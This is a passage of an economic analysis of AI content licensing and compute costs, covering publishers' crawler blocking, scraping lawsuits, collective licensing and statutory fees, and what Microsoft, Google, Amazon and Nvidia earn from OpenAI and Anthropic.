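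Some publishers have tried contract law. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes publishers who added terms to their websites that allow crawling only for search. They plan to bill AI companies for any other crawling and sue those that don't pay. This avoids the question of fair use, but the publisher has to show that the AI company accepted the contract even though its bot never clicked "agree".

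Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, can refuse a request before it reaches the site. In 2025 it began blocking AI bots by default on new sites and letting publishers charge per crawl. A crawler that requests a page receives a price and can either pay or leave. In July 2026 Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a wider version that would let customers charge for any page, dataset or software tool, with payment in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). In October it was still in closed beta (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

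Blocking of this kind keeps out a lot of traffic. People Inc. sees tens of thousands of different bots a day and blocks all but 38. Disguised bots are a harder problem. A manager at the *Financial Times* said one trial account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. In September 2026, around 300 publishers asked the US Congress to ban such bots.

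Resellers also limit what a publisher can charge for access. Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily crawl the web and sell access to what they collect, often to AI developers. Exa charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text, or a tenth of a cent per page. A developer that can buy an article from Exa at that price has little reason to pay the publisher more, so a publisher has to block the resellers as well as the developers.

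Cloudflare has since moved from charging per crawl to charging per use, so a publisher earns money only when its content contributes to an answer. Pachal cites a study of more than 548,000 pages, which found that about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its final answers. At that rate, a publisher needs a price per use almost seven times its price per crawl to earn the same amount. Pachal objects that the other 85 percent also has some value, since pages that ChatGPT reads but does not cite can still shape the answer. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report their own use, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts.

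### Lawsuits over bypassed barriers

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law passed in 1998, bans getting around a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work. An owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act without proving lost sales. If a court counted each article separately, a scraper that got past a barrier to copy a million articles would owe at least $200 million. If such a claim holds up in court, a barrier is much more valuable in negotiations than a robots.txt file.

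In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and several data scrapers, including SerpApi, which sends Google automated searches disguised as ordinary ones and sells the results. Reddit says Perplexity got Reddit posts in this way. On July 31, 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, reports that the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to bypass access controls through outside scrapers, which Reddit still has to prove.

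Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt and opposes suits of this kind, finds this one odd because the copyright in Reddit posts belongs to the users who wrote them, and because SerpApi was scraping Google's pages rather than Reddit's.

A court in California decided a similar case on the question of ownership. Google had sued SerpApi for getting around SearchGuard, Google's anti-scraping system. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the complaint on July 20, 2026. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, she did so because Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the people whose work appeared in the results. Google filed an amended complaint in August that cited licensing terms, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*. She dismissed what remained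 on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

In both cases, Google had put the barrier around other people's work. A newspaper that owns its articles and runs its own paywall does not have this difficulty, so the Canadian publishers' October suit against Anthropic, which concerns barriers on their own sites, may be a better test. Publishers are also suing suppliers to AI companies. News Corp accuses Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, of scraping its articles and selling them to these companies. A group of US newspapers that includes the *New York Times* has also sued Brave.

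### Why publishers can't block Google

A publisher can block OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers without losing many readers. Google is different because it uses one crawler, Googlebot, for both ordinary search and the AI answers above the search results. Sites can use a separate Google control, Google-Extended, and stay in search. This control covers training and products such as the Gemini app, but not the AI answers in search, which come through Googlebot (Сизов, 2026, *Нова політика Cloudflare змушує компанії зі штучним інтелектом платити видавцям за контент*). A publisher can forbid Google to show any excerpt of an article, but this also removes the description from the ordinary search result.

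Suppose Google sends a publisher readers worth 30 a year. If Google uses the publisher's articles in AI answers, a third of those readers no longer click through, which leaves the publisher with 20. The articles are worth 16 to Google in those answers, and Google loses nothing if one publisher disappears from search. If the publisher can refuse AI answers and stay in search, it keeps 30 without a deal. At price *p*, the publisher gains *p* − 10 from a deal and Google gains 16 − *p*, so an equal split gives a price of 13.

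If the publisher can refuse only by leaving search, its outside option is zero. It then gains 20 + *p* from a deal, and the equal split gives a price of −2, which means the publisher would pay Google. Google doesn't charge for search listings, so in practice the price is zero and the publisher ends up with 20 instead of the 33 it could have had.

By the same arithmetic, Google could lose this advantage if AI answers drove away so many readers that only 6 was left. The publisher would then have little to lose by blocking Googlebot, and the price would rise to 5. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google sent a third fewer readers to more than 2,500 sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. According to Briefly's *Yahoo Scout proves AI search can support publishers after all*, the analytics company Chartbeat found that small publishers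 had lost 60 percent of their search traffic, medium-sized ones 47 percent and large ones 22 percent. These figures don't separate the effect of AI answers from other changes, such as readers moving to video or Google changing its ranking. Still, small publishers seem to be closest to the point where they would lose little by blocking Googlebot, though Google would also lose least without them.

Cloudflare has tried to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. In July 2026 it announced that from September 15 it would by default block crawlers that combine search with AI training or agents on any page with advertisements (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). The default applies to new customers, new sites and everyone on the free plan, and owners can change it. It resembles collective bargaining because it blocks these crawlers on many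 sites at once, a step no single publisher could risk taking alone. It also shares the weakness that any site that switches the block off keeps its Google readers while sites that keep the block lose theirs.

Regulators could separate the two uses by order. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special status in search that lets the authority impose rules of conduct on the company. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI answers without leaving search. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI answers without paying them properly or giving them a real chance to refuse. In the example, a rule like the British one would raise the price from zero to 13 without setting any fee.

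Even Reddit, which has refused many others, lets Google crawl its site, and it now faces antitrust counterclaims over this. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, reports an allegation that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two smaller search engines lost access to Reddit on July 1, 2024, while Google kept it. US law generally lets a company choose its customers, so the counterclaims may fail. If they succeed, the damages would triple, and owners with the strongest content would need to be careful about selling access to only one buyer.

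### Selling together

Selling licenses jointly could get owners a better price, because developers can do without almost any one archive but not without all of them. It also takes fewer contracts. If 1,000 publishers deal separately with 20 developers, they need 20,000 contracts, while a collective needs 1,020, one with each publisher and one with each developer. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) makes the transaction-cost argument for collective licensing at length. The paper comes from the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licenses.

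SPUR, the largest new group of news publishers, writes common rules but does not sell anything, and its members still make their own deals with AI companies. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded it in February 2026, and it had more than 80 members by October. Its first rule gives developers a method for recording each time they retrieve, use, cite or display an article and for sending the records to the publisher. David Buttle, its co-founder, told the Reuters Institute that publishers are fragmented while the other side is "a handful of players with endless resources". A common record would help publishers check the sums they are owed, but only if developers agree to keep it.

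The RSL Collective does sell licenses. Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026, when the collective renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective. Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. The amount is secret, but it rises with Yahoo's revenue, and the collective divides the money according to use. Guaglione reports that each member's share depends on whether an AI product uses its content to check a fact, retrieves it or shows it to the user, and on whether the answer credits the publisher. An article that Scout uses only for checking earns less than election results that it displays in detail under AP's name.

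Since the fee depends on Yahoo's revenue, a new member increases the total payment only if its content brings in more users. Otherwise, its share comes out of what the other members would have received. This matters less while the total is growing, but publishers are still not paid according to how hard their content is to replace, as they would be under the Shapley value.

Yahoo is also an unusual customer because it helped develop the RSL standard and publishes news itself, so its signing is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google will sign. Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026) reports that Scout runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude and finds web pages through Microsoft's Bing. Yahoo therefore pays a model developer and a cloud provider before it pays any publishers.

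Mather Economics, a consulting firm for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported revenue at a combined rate of about $71 billion a year, so the publishers' share of that would be $11 billion to $25 billion a year. Even the lower figure is about 16 times all publicly priced license payments combined, and those payments cover several years. The estimate is a share of revenue, not profit, and the labs spend much of their revenue on computing power. A speaker for RSL told WAN-IFRA (2026), a world association of news publishers, that compensation for the vast majority is "effectively zero" today.

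Sag argues that a collective for AI training would fail because nobody can trace which works influenced a model's output, so the money would go to large owners who already have deals. The result would work more like a tax than a license. This objection is strong for training, and Balan and colleagues agree that no method of measuring influence yet works for billions of items. It is much weaker for a license like Yahoo's, because a search engine can log which pages it fetched to answer a question. Even so, most of the money is likely to go to large publishers because users ask about the topics they cover.

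Publishers' Licensing Services, a British collecting society, has worked on a collective license for AI training. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* predicted that the payments would be too small to transform anyone's business.

### Marketplaces and antitrust law

Microsoft has built a marketplace in which publishers sell access to their content for use in AI products. AP, USA Today Co. and People Inc. joined before its launch, and Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. An AP executive told Digiday, a trade magazine, that it was "very early days and experimental". Publishers compete with each other there on a platform owned by one of the buyers, which also owns the search index that Yahoo and others use. According to an analysis for the Brookings Institution,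 a US think tank, such markets could keep the old gatekeepers in place, though publishers have more power than their behaviour suggests. Cloudflare is in a similar position to Microsoft because it runs the system that publishers use to control AI crawlers' access to their sites. Whoever runs the market may own what Teece calls the bottleneck, and Cloudflare could come to earn more from the trade in content than most of the publishers who use it.

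Antitrust law limits how far owners can go in setting prices together, because competitors who agree on a price usually break it. Two American societies, ASCAP and BMI, collect small fees for songwriters from thousands of radio stations and bars by selling blanket licenses, which saves everyone a lot of contracts. The government sued them for price-fixing, and since 1941 they have operated under court decrees, which the law firm Steptoe suggests as a model for AI licenses. Under the decrees a society has to license anyone who asks, so it cannot threaten to withhold its music, and a judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree.

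In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that a blanket license is not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because songwriters were free to sell on their own. The RSL Collective also lets its members make separate deals, Digiday reports. Allowing such deals lowers the legal risk, but also the price. The ten archives earned far more by bargaining together than separately, but only because none of them sold on its own. An agreement not to sell separately is the kind that courts are most likely to condemn. Unless Congress exempts it from antitrust law, a lawful collective can therefore expect the savings from easier contracting but only part of the gain from bargaining as a group.

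### Payment set by law

Legislators can choose between several rules, which give owners different degrees of control:

- Under an *opt-in* rule, a developer needs permission first.
- Under an *opt-out* rule, a developer may copy unless the owner has objected.
- A *statutory license* lets anyone use the work for a fee fixed by law or by a public body, and the owner can't refuse. US law has had one for recordings of songs since 1909.
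- A *levy* is a charge on a product or industry that a collecting society distributes to owners. Many European countries have one on copying devices and blank discs.

In 2019 the EU allowed commercial text and data mining unless the rights owner objects. The effect on prices depends on whether developers notice the objection, and the same problems with robots.txt, stripped files and copies on other sites apply here. Owners who don't know about the rule end up letting developers use their work for free. The UK consulted on a similar change and received over 11,000 responses after a campaign by creative workers. In India, a government committee proposed a mandatory license in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and would pay a central body a royalty from their revenue once they sold a product.

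The economic case for a compulsory payment starts from the fact that several developers can train on the same text. Suppose a set of new textbooks costs 30 to write, and five developers would each gain 10 from training on it. No developer will pay 30 for a gain of 10, so nobody writes the books, although they would be worth 50 to the five developers combined. A levy of 6 on each developer would pay for the books and leave each of them 4 better off. A statutory license also prevents the problem Cournot described, in which many owners each ask for too much.

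A content platform can raise its own profit by sharing revenue with some creators, even if no law requires it, according to the model in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026). The platform doesn't need to know who used AI. In the model, each creator can make something by hand at a cost, have AI make it for free, or make nothing, and AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. Suppose half the audience wants jazz and half wants pop, and revenue from each genre is the square root of the product of its shares of audience and supply. Total revenue is 1 when supply is also split evenly, but if AI shifts supply to 90 percent pop, it falls to √(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1), or 0.89.

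The platform in this model pays because it bears the whole loss. If fewer people write textbooks, a frontier lab shares the loss with its rivals, so it has much less reason to pay voluntarily. This is the best economic argument for a law, but it supports payment for new work, and a levy that distributes money according to old catalogs would mostly reward owners for books that already exist.

Legislators would also have to set the right fee. A low fee would lose money for owners such as Reddit and News Corp, who can get more by refusing, while developers would respond to a fee that is too high by training on other text or in another country. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers, warns that mandatory terms may hold back the growth of a voluntary market. Dividing the money is also difficult. Chaimanowong notes that a fund that pays by volume, as Shutterstock's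 does, can encourage people to upload large numbers of AI-made pictures.

A law could at least require that authors get some of the money. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a paper that makes this point about the EU's opt-out. An owner who opts out can sell a license, but the owner is often a publisher or record label. The paper considers levies and residual rights, which are claims to payment that stay with the author after a sale. Both would do more than any of the voluntary schemes to help the novelist whose publisher keeps half of a license fee.

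In the United States, a statutory fee looks unlikely for now. The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in one case and argued that training on publishers' work can be fair use. If courts agree, developers would owe nothing under current law, so they would have a strong reason to oppose a fee.

### Do fees favor rich developers?

*Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, by the US advocacy group Public Knowledge, warns that licensing costs could become another barrier to entry. Whether they do depends mainly on how the fee works. The table compares a startup with a developer about the size of OpenAI in early 2026.

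| Fee | Startup with $10 million in revenue | Developer with $24 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 for each of 100,000 books | $500 million, or 50 times its revenue | $500 million, or 2 percent of its revenue |
| 10 percent of revenue | $1 million | $2.4 billion |

Charging a price per work shuts startups out, so large labs that have to pay may prefer individual licenses to a general rule. Charging a share of revenue lets startups in, which Doug Leeds, co-founder of the Internet Licensing Collective, gives as a reason for linking the fee to revenue. The Indian committee's proposal has a similar effect.

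A fee set as a share of revenue is still harder on companies with thin margins. Suppose two companies each have revenue of 100, and one has costs of 80 and the other 90. A fee of 15 percent leaves the first with a profit of 5 and the second with a loss of 5. Companies that build products on other people's models are often like the second because they already pay for the model and the computing power. Legislators would also have to decide who pays for an open-weight model, since its developer may earn nothing from it while the companies that run it earn revenue.

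Google's crawler may give it a bigger advantage than any fee. Cloudflare estimates that Google sees about twice as much of the web as other AI companies because publishers won't block it. Cloudflare has an interest in this, but the reason it gives is sound. As long as Google gets articles for its AI answers along with search while a new competitor has to buy them, voluntary licensing raises only the competitor's costs. A statutory fee that covered AI answers in search would apply to both.

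## What cloud and chip suppliers take

Developers pay far more for computing power, or *compute*, than for content. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. That is more than 14 times the total of all content licenses with public prices. Most of the money spent on compute goes to a few cloud providers, which pass much of it on to chip makers.

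Infrastructure suppliers earn money from the labs in four ways:

- A lab rents processors and data center space, or leases the chips themselves.
- A cloud provider sells a lab's models to its own customers and keeps part of the price.
- A lab pays a supplier a percentage of its revenue.
- A supplier owns shares in the lab, or lends it money that can turn into shares.

A lab owes its supplier for compute even if it loses money. A percentage of the lab's revenue is worth something only if the lab has customers, and equity pays off only if the lab's value rises. A supplier with all of these has income in bad years and also gains when the lab does well.

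### OpenAI and Microsoft

Leaked accounts put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft. Zitron, a critic of the industry who sells a newsletter about the "AI bubble", reported the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited documents that the *Financial Times* also verified. OpenAI has not published full accounts, and Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment until the company releases its own figures.

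| Cost in 2025 | Total | Paid to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue, such as running models for customers | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| Administration | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion |

OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft $1.32 for every dollar it took in. Zitron thinks the research payments were mostly for training. If so, most of the bill went toward future models. Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million that year, although it builds OpenAI's technology into its own Copilot products.

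Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, records $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments. The leaked figure of $17.2 billion covers a period that overlaps with this one by only six months, and a fast-growing bill could well have risen from that amount to $24.1 billion. Microsoft's figure does not confirm the leaked one exactly, but it makes a large error unlikely.

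Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter, about 11 percent of its total revenue, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That was more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices. The breakdown remains vague, as 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't separate the cloud rent from the revenue share.

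Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until January 2025. It then had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026 the companies changed the contract again so that OpenAI could also work with Amazon's cloud, AWS, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*.

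The April change also capped OpenAI's total revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Suppose a lab owes a supplier 20 percent of its revenue, up to a total of $40 million. Once the lab has taken in $200 million, it owes nothing more, and at $400 million the supplier's share of the total has fallen to 10 percent. The cap makes the royalty more like a debt the lab can pay off than a lasting share of its growth. Microsoft exchanged some of its claim on OpenAI's growth for a large order that does not depend on how well OpenAI's products sell.

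Microsoft also kept a claim on that growth through its stake of about 25 percent in OpenAI, for which it had paid $11.9 billion by June 2026. At the $852 billion valuation from March, the stake would be worth about $213 billion, or almost nine years of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the fiscal 2026 level. Accounting rules do not let Microsoft mark the stake up to that price, so its balance sheet lists all its investments of this type, including OpenAI, at $12.0 billion. Microsoft has not received either amount.

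### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025. A year later, it spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute, because it had ordered capacity in advance and sales grew faster than the cost of that capacity.

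In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, or $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of compute. The figure was below 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains this measure, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency. The compute costs include training and research as well as serving customers, so the measure does not give the profit on a sale.

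In the third quarter of 2026, the ratio fell to 1.72. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the decline in its margin mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter to about $17.0 billion, while its compute costs rose by $4.3 billion. Suppliers received about 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. Some of this probably paid for training models that will earn money later, so this quarter's figures may overstate the suppliers' share.

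### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Some of Anthropic's contracts bind it much more firmly than others. The table combines Zinner's account of the first filing with the updated minimum for Google from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
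| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | As above, or in part for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Google's chips, from Google and others | $125–150 billion, an estimate | Delivery 2028–2031 | Amount depends on delivery, pricing and use |

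Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, although Sean adds that it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. The SpaceXAI deal is unusual because the supplier develops the competing Grok models and can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expected its SpaceXAI bill to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, so a cancellation would leave it with a lot of computing capacity to replace.

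Press reports have given totals from $276 billion to $901 billion for what Anthropic owes, and they count different things:

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $389.9 billion | The same minimums as first filed, plus the whole SpaceXAI deal |
| $475 billion | Cloud contracts with all the main partners, including the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda |
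| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases, 70 percent of it non-cancelable |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus chip leases |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations at the end of September 2026, mostly for compute, running to 2045 |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the second, third and fifth totals. Kahn describes the $389.9 billion as a minimum, but it equals the sum of Zinner's figures for the three clouds and the $120.5 billion SpaceXAI ceiling, which Anthropic will not have to pay in full if either side cancels. Tully reports the $630 billion. The largest total, from an amended filing of November 10, appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

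Anthropic is due to pay about $70.7 billion for compute in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue stopped growing now, the compute bill alone would use all of it. Another $381 billion or so is due by the end of 2030. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can pay even in a poor year. He also warned that a lab with too little capacity loses customers to its competitors.

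### Models sold through the clouds

A business can buy a lab's model from the lab or through its existing cloud provider. Suppose a customer pays 100 for a model through a cloud provider, which keeps 20. If accounting rules treat the lab as the *principal*, the party that sells to the customer, the lab records revenue of 100 and a cost of 20. If the cloud provider is the principal and the lab is its supplier, the lab records revenue of 80. The lab's profit is the same in both cases, but its revenue is 25 percent higher in the first, and so is any ratio of revenue to compute costs.

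Before Anthropic published its accounts, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would examine this accounting choice closely, because it would determine whether audited revenue resembled the figures Anthropic had been announcing. Second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion comes to about $46 billion a year, close to the annualized $47 billion Anthropic gave in May, so the company probably kept the same treatment, whichever it was.

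Two labs' revenues are comparable only if both record sales through cloud providers in the same way. A lab that books the full price appears to capture value that goes to the cloud provider. Suppliers' accounts can also understate what they capture. Microsoft's $24.1 billion covers only what it received from OpenAI, and its revenue from Copilot subscriptions, which rely on OpenAI's models, appears elsewhere in its results.

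Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, according to Zinner, so part of what Anthropic pays these cloud providers comes back as sales. A cloud provider with its own models, like Google, can also steer customers toward those models. A lab has no comparable way to steer customers toward another cloud unless it also sells there, which the April change allowed OpenAI to do.

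### What chip makers take from the clouds

A cloud provider's revenue is a poor measure of what it keeps because the provider has to buy equipment before renting it out. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the September 2026 quarter, while Azure brought in $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). This means that very little of the cash from Azure has reached Microsoft's shareholders so far. It does not mean that Azure makes a loss, because some of the spending was for other parts of Microsoft and the equipment will earn money for years.

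Much of it went to Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, so it kept 67 cents of every dollar of sales before interest and tax. Its operating income was more than four times Anthropic's revenue in roughly the same three months. At that rate, Nvidia earns the combined value of all publicly priced content licenses in 19 hours.

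In the third quarter of Nvidia's fiscal 2027, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, and smaller clouds, industry and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Processors and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, according to Tully. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 percent, so if all the equipment came from Nvidia, its gross profit would be about 60 percent of the data center's cost. The real share is lower because the equipment also includes memory, networking and cooling from other companies.

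Nvidia has to order early from its own suppliers, and its commitments to them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. It also expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter. On its forecast sales of $130 billion, that is about $4 billion less gross profit than it would make at the current margin. Some of the profit may be moving to other chip makers. The memory manufacturers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also bought shares in Anthropic in its May 2026 financing, according to the announcement published by GIC, a Singapore government investment fund.

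### Which assets are generic

Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is coming to at least five clouds, including Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's. Labs and cloud customers whose software runs on Nvidia processors can therefore move between these clouds. This capacity is close to generic in Teece's sense, but only for buyers who need AI processors.

Google's chips, called TPUs, are more specialized because fewer suppliers offer them and a lab has to adapt its software to them. Anthropic has adapted its software, and others have made investments that depend on Anthropic, so these assets are cospecialized. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that one company bought TPUs to lease to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Lenders would hardly need such a large guarantee if they expected another customer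 to lease the chips at the same price.

A bargaining example shows why such deals need long contracts. Suppose a data center costs 60 to build and is worth 100 to the lab it was designed for. If it is worth 90 to other tenants, the owner can threaten to rent to them, and an equal split gives a rent of (100 + 90) / 2 = 95. If it is worth only 10 to others, the rent is 55 and the owner loses 5, because the lab can renegotiate after the owner has already spent the money to build. Nobody would build the second data center without a contract that fixes payment beforehand. The minimums in Anthropic's contracts fix payment in this way, and they also move the risk of weak demand from the clouds to the lab.

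The clouds' AI businesses depend heavily on the labs, but the companies as a whole do not. OpenAI accounts for about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*, which would put total AI sales at around $34 billion in fiscal 2026. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year. Still, Microsoft would keep almost nine tenths of its revenue if OpenAI left, while OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without somebody's data centers. OpenAI is protected because several clouds now want its business. Microsoft's position was strongest when it had the exclusive right to that business.

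### A shortage or a lasting bottleneck?

Compute was scarce in late 2026. Anthropic paid more for short-term capacity than for capacity it had reserved, as one would expect if buyers in a hurry had few alternatives. Nvidia's forecast of 75 percent revenue growth in the fiscal year to January 2028 is the clearest sign that suppliers expect the scarcity to continue. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, raised the forecast from 70 percent in November. However, Nvidia has an interest in a confident forecast, and sales can be high even when prices are falling.

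High profits also attract new capacity. Microsoft and its competitors are building quickly, as are newcomers like CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Telecom companies did so in the 1990s, until prices crashed. The split between cloud and lab changes fast when the lab's alternatives improve. Suppose capacity costs a cloud 60 to supply and is worth 100 to a lab. If every other cloud is full, the lab has no alternative, and splitting the gain of 40 equally gives a price of 80. If another cloud has spare capacity and would sell it at 65, the first cannot charge more than 65.

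Long contracts can keep suppliers' income high after a shortage ends. Anthropic owes Amazon minimum payments until 2036, even if compute becomes plentiful in 2029. But the minimums are set in dollars, so if contract prices follow the market down, Anthropic would get more capacity for its money. Suppliers also depend on the lab's ability to pay, as Zinner notes. In a crash deep enough to make compute cheap, some of the largest customers might be unable to meet their minimums, and the clouds would have to renegotiate.

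Anthropic has also begun to do some of the clouds' work itself. Tully reports that in some cases it will buy the chips and equip dedicated data centers that others operate, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes plans for data centers of its own. Its capital spending has been small so far, at $482 million in the first half of 2026. Under Teece's framework, an innovator that depends on someone else's specialized assets should generally own them if it has the cash, and Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

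A lab that owns its data centers avoids the cloud's markup but still has to buy chips, so the clouds' bottleneck looks more temporary than Nvidia's. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent over the past year while its sales doubled, which would be unusual for a supplier losing its hold on customers. The best evidence against a permanent Nvidia bottleneck is Anthropic's plan to spend up to $150 billion on capacity with Google's chips. Google can sell these chips to Nvidia's customers at a lower markup and still make money, and the more labs adapt their software to them, the less Nvidia can charge.

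Nvidia also agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Free models are good for a chip maker because every company that runs one needs hardware. They are less good for the frontier labs that compete with them, which are among the largest users of Nvidia's chips.

### Does the investment come back as revenue?

In these deals, a cloud provider invests in a lab, the lab spends some of the money on the provider's cloud, and the provider reports that spending as sales. Newsquawk argues that Microsoft in effect finances part of its own AI revenue. If so, cloud providers' reported revenue would overstate the value they capture from the people who use AI.

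Microsoft's cash investment in OpenAI can't account for most of the revenue it received from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. The investment totals $11.9 billion over several years, less than half of that revenue.

OpenAI's revenue covered about 38 percent of its costs in 2025, and most of the rest came from investors other than Microsoft. If customers' money covered every bill in the same proportion, about $6.6 billion of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft came from customers and $10.6 billion from investors or savings. Microsoft captured the full amount, but the $10.6 billion was not yet value that users had paid for, and that income will last only as long as investors are willing to cover the gap.

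Anthropic's bill looks more secure. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, after paying for compute, so customers could cover the bill. Google and Amazon nevertheless supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, and both have promised more. Some of it is explicitly tied to compute:

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
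| Shares bought in 2026 | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Further financing available | Up to $20 billion, partly dependent on revenue targets | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Financing as a share of that minimum | At most 25 percent | At most 18 percent |

Even if Anthropic draws everything available from Google and Amazon, customers or other investors would have to supply at least three quarters of the money. The amount available from Google could also shrink by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering. Amazon's money is more circular than Google's, because Anthropic gets it for using more of Amazon's capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it can choose to recover by paying less for what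 it buys from Anthropic.

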